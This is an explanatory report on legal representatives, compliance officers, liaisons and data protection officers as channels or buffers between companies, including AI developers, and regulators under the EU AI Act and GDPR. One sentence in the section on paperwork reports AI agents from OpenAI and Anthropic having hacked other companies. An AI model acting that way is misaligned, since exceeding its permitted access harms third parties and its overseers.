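# Legal representatives, compliance officers and regulatory liaisons as channels between AI developers and safety regulators

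## The roles, and what a regulator needs from them

Legal representatives, compliance officers and regulatory liaisons are the people and firms that deal with regulators on a company's behalf. Banks and drug makers have long had versions of these roles, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now do too. The law requires some of these appointments, and companies make others for convenience. An appointment gives officials someone to contact, and it can also affect how soon and how fully they learn of a danger already known inside the company.

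### Why regulators depend on the companies they regulate

A regulator of a complex industry gets much of what it knows from the industry itself. Companies learn of hazards in the ordinary course of business, from their own tests and from the complaints of customers and workers. *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) gives the example of tobacco companies, which knew that cigarettes were dangerous decades before government did. Chemical firms similarly knew about the health risks of vinyl chloride emissions before government did.

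Government research rarely gives regulators the information they lack. When the US Food and Drug Administration wanted to show that manufacturers were adding nicotine to cigarettes, its chemists tested tobacco, paper and filters hundreds of times, working nearly around the clock. They then spent weeks looking for particles of mica. Neither effort found anything useful, and the agency soon got far better information from within the industry.

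Legal powers to demand information are of limited help. An agency can demand only what the legislature has authorised it to demand, and Coglianese and colleagues note that officials still "must know what to ask for". Companies that answer a precise request rarely volunteer anything more. Companies risk little by staying silent, and every company in an industry gains if they all do, because regulators can use what they learn from one to write stricter rules for the rest. Companies break this silence when their interests diverge. A firm that can control a hazard cheaply may gain by revealing it, since its rivals will pay more to comply with any resulting rules. Coglianese and colleagues therefore advise regulators to look for such divergences and create them where none exist. A personal reporting duty works similarly inside a single company by giving one employee a reason to speak that colleagues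 lack.

Their model treats disclosure as all or nothing, which they acknowledge is a simplification. Much of a company spokesperson's work is choosing which facts to disclose, when, and with what explanation.

AI has the same gap, and it may be wider. Developers know which safety problems came up during development and how their models did on internal tests, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that much of this never reaches policymakers. Models used only in-house are even harder to oversee because, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), regulators cannot independently establish that they exist, let alone what they can do. Regulators even need a rule to find out which companies to ask. New York requires large developers of the most capable models to file a disclosure statement with a state office before they develop or operate one, while California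 relies on officials to work out which companies its law covers.

### Frontier developers and the AI Office

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable models of their time, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They are subject to the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page describes as the world's first comprehensive legal framework on AI. The Act sorts AI systems by risk and places separate duties on each *provider* of a *general-purpose AI model*, meaning the company that develops a model able to do many kinds of task and places it on the market. Providers of the most capable of these models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, have extra duties, such as assessing and reducing that risk. The European Commission applies the rules to anyone who places such a model on the EU market, wherever they are based.

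The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises these providers, while national authorities supervise other AI systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Providers have had to meet their duties since August 2025, but the powers to enforce them began only on 2 August 2026. According to Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026), the Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself (with access to source code if necessary) and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. The Commission can impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine a provider just for refusing a request for information, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

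So far the Office has preferred dialogue with providers to formal enforcement. The European Commission, in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its first choice, to be used before its formal powers. Most of the large developers, though not Meta, have also signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary text that providers can use to show they meet their duties.

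### Three roles

A *local representative* is a person or firm that a foreign company appoints within a jurisdiction to receive and answer communications from the authorities there. Friedl, writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, calls this appointment a cornerstone of EU digital and product safety law. It appears in the rules on data protection, online platforms and medical devices, and in the AI Act. The company sets the representative's tasks in a written contract, the *mandate*. The representative works for the company but also has legal duties. Under the AI Act, it must be able to check that the provider has drawn up the required technical documentation, keep a copy available for at least ten years, and hand it over when an authority makes a reasoned request. It must also resign, and tell the authority why, if it thinks the provider is breaking the law.

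A *compliance officer* is an employee who checks that the company obeys the rules. The role is most developed in banking. The Basel Committee, where bank supervisors agree common standards, recommends in its guidelines *Compliance functions* (2026) that every bank have a head of compliance who is independent of the business lines. The head of compliance reports to senior management and has access to the board when necessary, but the guidelines do not ask the officer to send findings to the supervisor routinely. Compliance officers' personal legal duties vary a good deal. Many have none beyond their employment contract, while others hold posts defined by statute, such as the money laundering reporting officer, who decides whether a suspicion about a customer must go to the authorities.

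The *regulatory liaison* is the employee or team through whom a company communicates with a regulator or an outside evaluator. The law usually places no personal duties on the holder, and no one claims that the post is independent. Deloitte's *Navigating regulatory risk*, a consultancy's advice to banks and securities firms, describes the liaison as acting "on behalf of executive management and the board of directors". Deloitte's *Regulatory management as strategy* (2024) describes the daily work in more detail. Liaison staff log each request from bank examiners, assign someone to answer it and review the draft answer. They coach business units on the "do's and don'ts" of an examination, attend meetings where they can, and arrange for designated executives to act as chaperones.

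One person can hold more than one of these posts. The Basel Committee expects that compliance staff may also deal with regulators on the bank's behalf, so the same employee may both check the bank's conduct and speak for it.

### Paperwork and news of danger

Companies send regulators a great deal of information, most of it routine. *Risk-relevant information*, such as news of an incident, a bad test result or a failed safeguard, is the part that would change a regulator's view of a danger. The technical file that a local representative keeps for ten years is compliance paperwork. It can be complete and on time without including risk-relevant information, such as a recent finding that a safeguard it describes does not work. Christoph worries that the AI Act as a whole could produce paperwork that satisfies a legal requirement "without generating actionable safety information".

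Information can reach the regulator in two ways. In *reporting unasked*, the company must volunteer it. Under the AI Act, for example, a provider must notify the Commission when it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models. In *answering on request*, the regulator must first know enough to ask. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that in December 2026 the Commission was assessing replies from the two companies about AI agents that had hacked other companies. Journalists had been covering the OpenAI case since July, so the Commission had something to ask about, but it would have had no such prompt for a failure that nobody outside the company knew about.

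Liaison teams tend to respond to regulators rather than volunteer information. In the communications plan that Deloitte proposes, senior managers escalate "significant and material news" to the regulator, while the liaison's tasks are mostly responding to letters and logistical requests and asking examiners to clarify what they want.

### Channel or buffer

The management researchers Meznar and Nigh (1995), in *Buffer or Bridge?*, drew a related distinction between public affairs activities that "bridge" American firms to their social and political environment and those that "buffer" firms from it. According to the definitions quoted in the blog post *Buffering activities*, a bridging firm adapts to outside expectations, while a buffering firm tries to influence its environment and keep it from "interfering with internal operations". A firm can do both at once.

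A reporting role can be defined as a *channel* if risk-relevant information reaches the regulator sooner or more completely because the role exists, and as a *buffer* if the role delays, reduces or stops information that would otherwise have reached the regulator. A liaison who answers every letter politely and on time is still a buffer if the engineers would have told an examiner more on their own. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the role, so the evidence about any particular post tends to be circumstantial.

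Companies still have legitimate reasons for wanting a single point of contact. The consultant Bob Hartheimer argues in American Banker's *Pick a point person to manage your bank's regulatory tasks* that when several executives deal with regulators alongside their main jobs, examiners get mixed signals and trust suffers. Somebody also has to check that answers are accurate and complete before they go out, because an engineer guessing in a meeting can unintentionally mislead an official. Companies also have trade secrets and legal rights to protect. In the United States, a firm that resists an agency's subpoena can usually take the dispute through several stages of review, and a casual remark by an employee might compromise its position.

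These reasons vary in strength. Secrecy is a good reason to be careful about what becomes public, but a weaker reason to withhold facts from a regulator that must keep them confidential, as *Article 55, EU AI Act* requires for information regulators receive on models with systemic risk. Consistency has a drawback that its advocates mention less often. If the head of safety testing and the head of product would describe the same model differently, their disagreement is itself relevant to risk, and the regulator won't see it if a liaison reconciles their accounts before the meeting. Even Deloitte, which recommends speaking "with one voice", warns banks against seeming to control all communication between executives and senior supervisors, though its warning is about the impression supervisors might form. Hartheimer goes further and wants banks to convey bad news even faster than good. A central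 contact who did that would clearly be a channel, but little in the job description requires it.

### Four questions to put to any role

Titles and organisation charts reveal little about which way a role works. Four questions get closer:

1. Does the holder learn of the risk?
2. Must the holder report it unasked?
3. What happens to the holder for speaking, or for staying silent?
4. Can the recipient understand the report and act on it?

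Whether someone in one of these roles learns of a risk depends partly on their access to staff and documents. The Basel Committee says compliance staff should be able to talk to any employee and open any file that their work requires. A representative outside the company starts with much less access, and Friedl points out that verifying a provider's compliance with the AI Act may require a wide range of internal documents. A company may also choose not to test for a hazard, because knowing about it would bring pressure to make expensive changes, and then there are no test results to find.

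Without a duty to report, the default is silence, because the person in the role needs some other reason to start an awkward conversation with a regulator. If the duty falls on the company alone, executives can decide among themselves that an event does not need to be reported. When a named person also has a duty to report, executives have to persuade or overrule that person first.

A compliance officer is usually an employee, and so exposed to pressure from the employer. Verhage, in a book on the anti-money-laundering industry, describes the bank compliance officer as "trapped between crime fighting objectives and commercial goals". The chapter *Roles of compliance officers* uses a corruption scandal involving the company Yara in Libya to illustrate the undue pressure such staff can face during corporate wrongdoing. Legal penalties for silence counter this pressure but have side effects.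 The New York City Bar Association (2023) warned that fear of personal liability threatens the quality of compliance work in finance, where some institutions already struggle to recruit and keep qualified people. The Basel Committee provides a modest protection by asking banks to tell the supervisor when a head of compliance leaves, and why, which at least makes a quiet dismissal harder.

The value of a report depends on what the regulator can do with it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that incident reporting narrows the gap between what industry and government know, but stresses the need to weigh the reliability of reports against the resources required to process them. Staffing already limits what the AI Office can process. It had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 on its AI safety team and 34 on regulation and compliance, a Commission official told Soares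 (2026) for *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Chloé Touzet of the research and advocacy group SaferAI put the number working on enforcement at about 35. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. If a reporting duty produced many trivial notices, the same few dozen people would have to process them while trying to identify the serious ones.

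## The local representative under European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, applies to many companies that have no office in the EU, and Article 27 requires most of them to appoint a local representative. A 1995 directive had already required a representative in every member state where a foreign company used equipment to process personal data. Regulators read "equipment" so broadly that storing one cookie on a user's device was enough, according to *The WhatsApp wake up call for companies doing business in the EU*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. Yet very few foreign companies seem to have appointed a representative under the directive, according to the IAPP's later guide, *Representatives under Art. 27 of the GDPR*.

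### Who must appoint one

The GDPR distinguishes a *controller*, which decides why and how to process personal data, from a *processor*, which handles data on a controller's behalf. Article 27 applies to either one if it has no establishment in the EU but offers goods or services, even free ones, to people there or monitors how they behave there.

The European Data Protection Board, through which national data protection authorities agree common guidance, illustrates the requirement for a representative in its 2019 guidelines on the GDPR's territorial scope. A website run from Turkey sells printed family photo albums, has pages in French, Dutch and German, and delivers only to France, Germany and the Benelux countries. It must have a representative in one of those countries, and one is enough for the whole EU. The Board recommends choosing the country where most of the affected people live,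 so an Indian drug company with trial patients mainly in Belgium should appoint someone there.

Foreign public authorities don't need a representative. Neither does a company whose processing is occasional, involves no large-scale use of sensitive data or criminal records, and is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. The EDPB reads these conditions strictly. Processing is occasional only if it happens irregularly and outside the company's normal business, and any likely risk rules out the exemption, even one that is not high. A business with regular European customers would struggle to qualify. A company that fails to appoint a required representative risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2 percent of its group's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

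### The mandate and the record

In practice the mandate is often an ordinary service contract. The representative can be a private individual, a law firm, a consultancy or a company that does only this work, and can serve many clients. The EDPB recommends that a firm acting as representative name one lead contact for each client.

Neither the client nor the representative has to tell any authority about the appointment. The client must name its representative to the people whose data it collects, usually in its privacy notice, and the authorities should be able to find the name easily. An official who wants to contact a foreign company may therefore have to start by looking for the name on its website.

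The representative's main direct duty is to keep a copy of the client's record of processing activities. Article 30 of the GDPR requires the record to include the purposes of the processing, the kinds of people and data involved, who receives the data and, where possible, a general description of the security measures. The client writes the record and must keep the representative's copy current. The representative must be able to produce the copy when an authority asks.

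Like the technical file under the AI Act, this is compliance paperwork. It can list encryption as a security measure and leave out that the encryption failed last month.

### What happens when an authority writes

An authority with a question can write to the representative, the client or both, because the mandate must allow people to address the representative "in addition to or instead of" the client. The representative should normally be able to correspond in the authority's language. It can hand over the record directly, but it sends other questions to the client, which decides what to answer, and then passes the answer back. The authority can also order the representative to provide information, and Article 31 requires the representative to cooperate with the authority's work.

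The EDPB expects the representative to be able to "facilitate any informational or procedural exchange" between the authority and the client. It lists no duty to check whether the client's answer is true, to investigate the client, or to tell the authority about a suspected breach. The GDPR also has no counterpart to the AI Act's duty to resign and inform the authority.

The Board holds that the representative acts under the client's "direct instruction", so it thinks an outside data protection officer (DPO), the independent adviser that the GDPR requires in some organisations, cannot also be the representative. It gives the example of someone who, as DPO, advises a company that a decision breaks the GDPR and then, as representative, has to announce that decision to the person it affects. CEDPO (2019), a confederation of European DPO associations, saw no conflict because, in its view, both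 the DPO and the representative would only be relaying what the company had decided. The two bodies disagreed about how independent a DPO has to be, but they agreed that the representative passes on the client's decisions, including those the representative believes to be unlawful.

### The dispute over liability

For several years it was unclear whether a representative could be punished for what its client did. Under the last sentence of Recital 80 of the GDPR, the representative "should be subject to enforcement proceedings" if the client fails to comply. But a recital explains the aims of an EU law and is not an operative rule, and none of the GDPR's articles clearly repeats the point.

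The EDPB read the sentence literally in its draft guidelines of November 2018, under which authorities would be able to act against a representative "in the same way as against controllers or processors", including by fining it. The GDPR's highest fines are €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a small consultancy in Dublin acting as a representative might have owed millions for something its client did in California.

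The case for holding representatives liable is that fines on a company with no assets in Europe are hard to collect, while a representative is within reach. Dutch law already did this under the 1995 directive, treating the representative as if it were the controller. In 2014 the Dutch data protection authority ordered WhatsApp to appoint a representative or pay €10,000 a day, up to €1 million. WhatsApp told a court in The Hague that it could not find any firm willing to accept the risk, but the court rejected this excuse in November 2016. According to Simmons & Simmons' *No processing without representation* (2016), the judges thought WhatsApp could have agreed to cover any fines its representative received. WhatsApp set up an Irish establishment before the penalty became final, so it no longer needed a representative.

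CEDPO based its objection to the draft mainly on the GDPR's text. The articles on fines and damages list the bodies that can owe them, and representatives are not on the list. An earlier draft of the GDPR from the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate EU laws, had included a clause on fining representatives, but the final law omitted it.

The law firm Mintz made the economic argument in *That Local Representative Problem*, writing from the point of view of American companies. Liability would raise the price of representation and might reduce the number of firms offering it. Some foreign companies would then stay out of Europe because they could not afford to comply with this one rule, and consumers would have less choice. An indemnity, in which the client promises to cover the representative's fines, would help only if local law enforced it.

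This seems right, though there is little evidence for it. The only concrete example is WhatsApp's failed search, and WhatsApp was fighting the requirement in court. The Dutch judges' answer also has a weakness, because an indemnity is worth least when it comes from the sort of company that ignores fines.

Liability for a client's breaches would also give representatives a reason to ask for the client's security audits before signing, and to drop a careless client. But once a representative had signed, it would share the client's interest in keeping a breach quiet, because both might be fined. If the aim is to alert the regulator to danger, it would make more sense to penalise the representative for failing to report what it knows than for what its client did.

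The EDPB changed its position in its final guidelines of November 2019. The law firm Mishcon de Reya called this a "notable about-turn" in *No direct liability for EU representatives under GDPR says EDPB*. According to the Board's new text, the legislators intended to let authorities start proceedings "through" the representative. An authority can send the representative an order or a fine meant for the client, but the client must pay the fine. The representative is directly liable only for its own duties, which are to keep the record and to provide information when an authority orders it to.

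The High Court in London reached a similar result in *Rondon v LexisNexis Risk Solutions* (2021). Baldo Sansó Rondón, a businessman living in Italy, objected to a profile of him in a database that banks and other businesses use to screen for money laundering. The database belonged to World Compliance, an American company whose representative was LexisNexis. Rondón sued LexisNexis, asking the court to order it to erase his data, tell everyone who had seen the profile, and pay compensation.

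LexisNexis argued that a representative is just a contact point. Rondón replied that it is the foreign company's local embodiment, there to ensure that the company complies with the law. Mrs Justice Collins Rice did not fully accept either view. According to Wiggin's *High Court rules that the EU representative of a foreign data controller*, she found the role "an enriched one, active rather than passive", and thought the importance of the record-keeping duty "hard to overstate". But she struck out the claim. A representative has no power to correct or erase data in its client's systems, so it could not provide the remedies Rondón wanted. She also thought that legislators who wanted to create such a far-reaching liability would have done so in an article, not in one sentence of a recital.

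The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection authority, did not want the wider power either. Out-Law's *Data reps not liable for actions of data controllers, says UK judge* quotes the judge as noting that the ICO had "no expectation of holding representatives liable" for anything beyond their own functions and cooperation. The ruling does not bind EU courts, and the judge gave Rondón permission to appeal.

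Bindmans' *Challenging due diligence databases and GDPR* (2021) points out that, because of the decision, people in Rondón's position now have to ask an English court for permission to serve a claim abroad, which adds cost and delay. Bindmans also expected representatives to keep asking clients for indemnities even though the decision favoured them.

### Enforcement against companies without a representative

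The Dutch authority's case against Locatefamily.com shows how little an authority can do when a foreign company won't cooperate. The website publishes names, addresses and phone numbers so that people can find lost relatives and old friends. Lewis Silkin's *Hamlet once said to appoint an Art 27 rep or not* (2021) recounts that the site advertised details of more than 350 million people, many of whom had never registered and did not know how their data had got there. About 700,000 lived in the Netherlands. People who wanted their details removed had nobody in the EU to ask, and by July 2019 several European authorities had received complaints.

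The site's operator answered the Dutch authority's questions by saying that it was not in the EU and had no representative and offered no services there. The authority disagreed about the services and investigated with nine other European authorities and Canada's privacy commissioner. Its research into the site's web host suggested that the operator might be in Canada, but it never established where the operator was formally based, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Locatefamily.com fined EUR 525,000 for failure to appoint an EU representative* (2021).

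In December 2020 the authority fined the operator €525,000 for having no representative. It also gave the operator until 18 March 2021 to appoint one, according to the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Fine of 525,000 euros for Locatefamily.com* (2021), with another €20,000 due for every two weeks of delay after that, up to €120,000. By January 2022 the total had reached €645,000, the most the authority could charge under that decision. Kroet (2022), in *Locatefamily.com sees GDPR fine increased over refusal to pay*, reported that the operator had not paid and still refused to say where it was.

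A representative would have given the people listed on the site somewhere to send their removal requests, and its contract might have shown who the client was. It would not have solved the problem of getting the fine paid, because the EDPB's final view is that a representative is not liable for its client's fines.

Companies that deny the GDPR applies to them usually also deny that they need a representative. Clearview AI, an American company that provides facial recognition searches to police forces, is fighting a £7.5 million fine from the ICO on these grounds. It argues that its technology does not monitor behaviour (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). Monitoring is one of the two activities that bring a foreign company under the law and so under Article 27. Clearview also argues that work for foreign police is exempt, which the campaign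 group Privacy International disputes. The Court of Appeal scheduled three days of hearings for October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). Vlačihová, in the Czech article *60 miliard tváří*, treats Clearview as a test of Europe's tools for enforcing the GDPR and judges that the test is going badly.

Even a local office does not guarantee prompt payment. Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises several of the largest American technology companies through their Irish subsidiaries. It has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines but received barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). A court must confirm each Irish fine before the company has to pay it. These companies are at least easy to find, and they respond in court.

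Authorities seem to be taking missing representatives more seriously. Bell writes in *GDPR EU representative enforcement continues* that they increasingly fine foreign companies for not having one. Bell runs DataRep, which sells representation, and so has an interest in saying this, but the reasoning is plausible. An authority can prove that a company has no representative without first investigating how it handles data, and can use that breach to push the company into talking.

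In *The bad guys do not appoint Art. 27 representatives” but get fined!*, a blog post published by Prighter, another commercial provider, Maetzler and Sator quote the *Rondon* judgment's description of an appointment as "an important signal that the controller is engaging with the GDPR". If an appointment signals this, the arrangement is limited, because authorities have representatives mostly for companies that were already willing to deal with them.

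The UK kept the Article 27 requirement after leaving the EU, but the representative must be in the UK rather than the EU. Ministers then proposed abolishing the requirement through the Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill, which they promoted as a way to cut paperwork for business. The bill lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 general election, and the requirement remains in the official text of the UK law.

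### How the role answers the four questions

A representative usually learns little about risks inside its client, because it relies on the client's own record of its data processing and whatever else the client chooses to send. Complaints are a partial exception, because people can write to the representative directly. It might notice a sudden run of letters about leaked phone numbers before any authority does.

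The representative has no duty to report what it notices. Article 33 of the GDPR requires a controller to notify the authority of a personal data breach, without being asked, within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. That duty belongs to the controller alone. A representative may deliver the notice, but Article 27 gives it no role if the controller decides not to send one.

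A representative that speaks up could lose its contract, and a firm with many clients would also have to consider what the others would think. Article 27 does not protect it. The firm can safely stay silent as long as it keeps the record and obeys orders for information. The liability dispute did not change this, because it concerned who pays for the client's breaches, not what a representative should disclose.

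Any information that does get through reaches a specialist authority that can generally understand it and has the power to order changes. A local representative who writes in the authority's language makes the information easier to understand. But the representative is often an outside firm that cannot explain its client's systems, and a client that sends all correspondence through the firm can keep its own engineers from dealing with the authority directly. An official who suspects that an answer is incomplete must then send another question through the representative.

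## The data protection officer

Many organisations that handle personal data must also appoint a data protection officer, or DPO. A DPO is better placed than an Article 27 representative to learn of problems, because the law gives the DPO access to the processing and some protection against retaliation. Thomas Helbing's *Data Protection Officer (Articles 37-39 GDPR)*, a legal commentary, calls the role "an instrument of self-monitoring". The DPO monitors and advises but cannot give orders, and the organisation remains responsible for obeying the law.

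### Appointment, access and independence

Article 37 of the GDPR requires public authorities, apart from courts acting in their judicial role, to have a data protection officer (DPO). It also requires one for any organisation whose core activities involve regular and systematic monitoring of people on a large scale, or large-scale processing of sensitive data or criminal records. A hospital needs a DPO because it cannot treat patients safely without using their health records. A small manufacturer that handles personal data mainly to pay its staff usually does not need one. National law can require a DPO in other cases, as Germany's does for private companies. The DPO can be an employee or an outside contractor, and a corporate group can share one.

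Under Article 38, the organisation must involve the DPO "properly and in a timely manner" in all data protection issues. It must give the DPO the resources the work requires and access to personal data and processing operations. It may not instruct the DPO on how to carry out the tasks, or dismiss or penalise the DPO for performing them. The DPO reports directly to the highest level of management, so a head of engineering should not be able to soften a bad finding before those managers see it.

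Under Article 39 of the GDPR, the DPO informs and advises the organisation and its staff, monitors compliance (including through training and audits), and advises on the impact assessments that risky processing requires. The DPO must also cooperate with the data protection authority and act as its contact point. These tasks do not include a duty to report the employer. A DPO may consult the authority on any matter "where appropriate", but the GDPR does not say when a DPO must.

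Article 38 also binds the DPO to secrecy or confidentiality, in line with EU or national law. In Germany this partly protects people who complain, because the DPO may not reveal their identities without their consent. Under guidance that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017, a DPO bound by secrecy may still ask the authority for advice. This gives a cautious DPO some room to alert the authority to a problem, since it is hard to ask for advice about one without revealing that it exists.

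Managers can reject the DPO's advice. The 2017 guidance recommends that they record their reasons and let the DPO present a dissenting opinion to top management. A written dissent could be valuable evidence for an authority, but only if the authority knows enough to ask for it.

### A breach at Twitter, from discovery to notice

Under Article 33, a company that reports a breach after the 72-hour deadline must explain the delay in its notice. A December 2020 decision by Ireland's Data Protection Commission describes how Twitter handled a software bug in the winter of 2018–19. The case shows how a DPO fits into this process and how a company can leave the DPO out.

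The bug affected people who used Twitter on Android phones and had restricted their posts to approved followers. If they changed their account's email address, their posts could become public without their knowledge. On 26 December 2018 a contractor that handled bug reports for Twitter received a report of the problem and passed it to Twitter's American parent company, where security staff and then lawyers examined it. By 3 January the lawyers had recognised that it might be a personal data breach.

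Twitter's internal procedure required staff to alert the DPO at this point, but they missed that step. The DPO and the Irish subsidiary, which was legally the controller of European users' data, learned of the bug only on 7 January. The subsidiary notified the Commission the next day.

Twitter argued that the 72 hours began on 7 January, when its Irish subsidiary learned of the breach. The Commission held that the subsidiary should have known by 3 January at the latest, because a controller must make sure that the companies processing data for it report breaches to it promptly. That put the deadline at 6 January, so the notice was about two days late. The Commission fined the subsidiary €450,000 for the delay and for keeping inadequate records of the breach.

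This was the right result if regulators are to hear of danger early. If the clock had started only when the news reached the DPO or the Irish office, a company could have gained time by telling them late. The fine also fell on the company with the duty to notify, not on the DPO, who could hardly have reported a bug that nobody had mentioned.

A breach notice must describe what happened and, where possible, roughly how many people and records it affected. It must also give the likely consequences, what the company is doing about them, and the name of the DPO or another contact who can provide more information. The company can send details in stages as it learns them. Hickman, quoted by White & Case (2026), says initial reports are "very high-level of necessity" and that a fuller investigation and report follow. Much of the information relevant to risk may therefore arrive in the follow-up,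 when the authority is asking the DPO questions.

Controllers must also document every breach, including those they decide not to report, so that the authority can check their decisions. This record can reveal a breach that a company wrongly dismissed as harmless, but the authority has to ask for the record.

### Whether the Digital Omnibus has changed the rule

The deadline and threshold for notifying the authority of breaches have not changed, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing both as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Companies would have 96 hours instead of 72, and would have to notify the authority only of breaches "likely to result in a high risk" to people (LexBlog, 2025).

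The Council of the EU agreed its negotiating position in October 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that talks between the institutions can begin only once the European Parliament has settled its own position. Parliament's work then paused because of a split within its largest political group, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a news item from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv.

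A May 2026 draft by the Council of the EU (2026) kept the high-risk threshold but restored the 72-hour deadline. Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026), a Spanish analysis published after the October agreement, describes the Council as proposing longer deadlines but stresses that no obligation has changed yet.

Hickman expects the extra day to make "very little difference for most companies", given how general first notices are. The change in threshold would matter more. At present a company can stay silent only if it can say that a breach is *unlikely* to put people at risk. Under the proposal it could stay silent unless a *high* risk was likely, and it would make that judgement itself, when it may know little about what went wrong. Twitter could at least have argued that its bug fell below the higher threshold.

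The EDPB and the EU institutions' own data protection supervisor both supported the higher threshold and longer deadline for breach notices, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*. The May draft would also have the EDPB publish lists of circumstances that do and do not point to a high risk, which would leave companies less room to judge the risk in their own favour. Companies would still have to document every breach, but they would no longer have to report some that they must report now. An authority would see those only if it requested the records.

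### Dismissal and conflicts of interest

The GDPR bans dismissing a DPO for performing the DPO's tasks, but an employer can still give another reason, such as a reorganisation. In *Leistritz*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided in June 2022, a German company had dismissed its DPO, who was also its head of legal affairs, and said that it was moving both functions to outside providers. German law went further than the GDPR. It allowed an employer to dismiss such a DPO only for a serious reason, even if the dismissal had nothing to do with data protection, and a reorganisation did not qualify.

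The CJEU rejected the company's argument that the GDPR left no room for this extra protection. Member states may protect DPOs more strongly, provided that they do not undermine the GDPR's aims. A national law would undermine them if, for example, it prevented an employer from removing a DPO who is no longer qualified or does not do the job properly. A DPO's job security therefore depends partly on national law. Where that law adds no protection, a DPO who loses the post in a reorganisation may have to show that the reorganisation was a pretext.

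The CJEU applied the same reasoning in *X-FAB Dresden* (2023), where a company had removed its DPO from the post but kept the person on staff. The employee also chaired the works council, the elected body that represents a German company's workers. A state data protection authority had asked for the removal because it considered the two posts incompatible.

The GDPR lets a DPO hold other posts if they create no conflict of interest. The CJEU held that a conflict exists if the other post would have the DPO decide the purposes and methods of processing personal data, because the DPO would then be checking decisions they had helped make. It left the German courts to apply this test to the facts, and in June 2023 Germany's Federal Labour Court held that the chair of a works council cannot be the DPO, since the council decides what employee data to request and how to use it.

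National authorities had already fined companies over such conflicts. In 2020 Belgium's authority fined a company €50,000 because its DPO also ran its compliance, risk management and audit departments. In 2022 the Berlin authority fined a retail company €525,000 because its DPO was also managing director of two firms that processed data on its behalf. The Belgian case matters to any company that wants one person to deal with all its regulators, because someone who runs a compliance department decides how that department uses personal data and so may not be independent enough to be the DPO.

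### What DPOs told the authorities

In 2023, twenty-five data protection authorities examined how organisations treat their DPOs. The EDPB published the combined results in January 2024 as *Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers*. The authorities chose their own methods and samples. Miller (2024) reports in *EDPB Adopts Report on the Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* that Ireland's authority sent questionnaires to 100 organisations.

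The EDPB found the answers encouraging. According to A&O Shearman's summary, *European Data Protection Board adopts report on Data Protection Officers* (2024), most DPOs said they had the necessary skills and knowledge, received training, had clear tasks and could act independently. The EDPB also found that some organisations had failed to appoint a required DPO, had not given the DPO enough resources or had assigned the DPO conflicting duties. Some DPOs had no direct line to top management, although the GDPR guarantees them one.

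These results probably make the role look more effective than it is. Organisations and their DPOs were answering an authority that could fine the organisation for mistreating its DPO, so both had a reason to describe the arrangement favourably. A DPO may also feel well informed without being so. Twitter's DPO, for example, could not have complained about missing the bug report before learning that it existed. A better test would compare an organisation's incident log with the dates its DPO heard of each incident.

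### What a departure tells a regulator

In November 2022, two weeks after Elon Musk bought Twitter, three senior officials resigned: Damien Kieran, the chief privacy officer; Lea Kissner, the chief information security officer; and Marianne Fogarty, the chief compliance officer. Kieran was also the company's DPO. The press reported the departures almost immediately, and the Irish Data Protection Commission contacted the company.

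The Commission asked who was now the DPO and whether the Irish subsidiary still made the decisions about European users' data. If the subsidiary did not, Twitter could lose the right to deal mainly with the Irish authority. Within days Twitter told the Commission that it had an acting DPO, which filled the vacancy but did not explain why the three had left.

A departure is weak evidence by itself, since people also leave for better jobs or because they dislike a new owner. Twitter had just dismissed about half its staff, so resignations could be expected in every department. But these three people were responsible for privacy, security and compliance, and they left together while the company was rapidly changing its products. Their departures gave the Commission good reason to ask questions, though they did not show whether any particular safeguard had failed.

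The GDPR does little to help a regulator interpret a DPO's departure. A company must send the authority its DPO's contact details, so a change of DPO may appear as an administrative update, or not at all if the address is a shared mailbox. Neither the company nor the departing DPO has to give reasons, and the DPO's duty of secrecy still discourages a frank account. Under the Basel Committee's guidelines, by contrast, banks should tell their supervisor why a head of compliance has left. Under the Council's May 2026 draft of the Digital Omnibus, companies would still have to publish the DPO's contact details but would no longer have to send them to the authority.

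### The four questions

The data protection officer (DPO) often learns of the risk, and much more reliably than an outside representative does. The DPO can ask for access to any processing of personal data and must be involved in data protection issues from an early stage. But a right of access is most useful to someone who already suspects a problem. To learn of a new incident, the DPO depends on engineers and lawyers following an internal procedure.

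The GDPR does not require the DPO to report problems to the authority unasked. The company must report a breach if it meets the threshold, and the DPO advises on whether it does. If managers wrongly decide that a breach is harmless, the DPO can object, record the objection and consult the authority. The reporting gap is larger outside breaches, because most bad audit findings do not trigger any notice.

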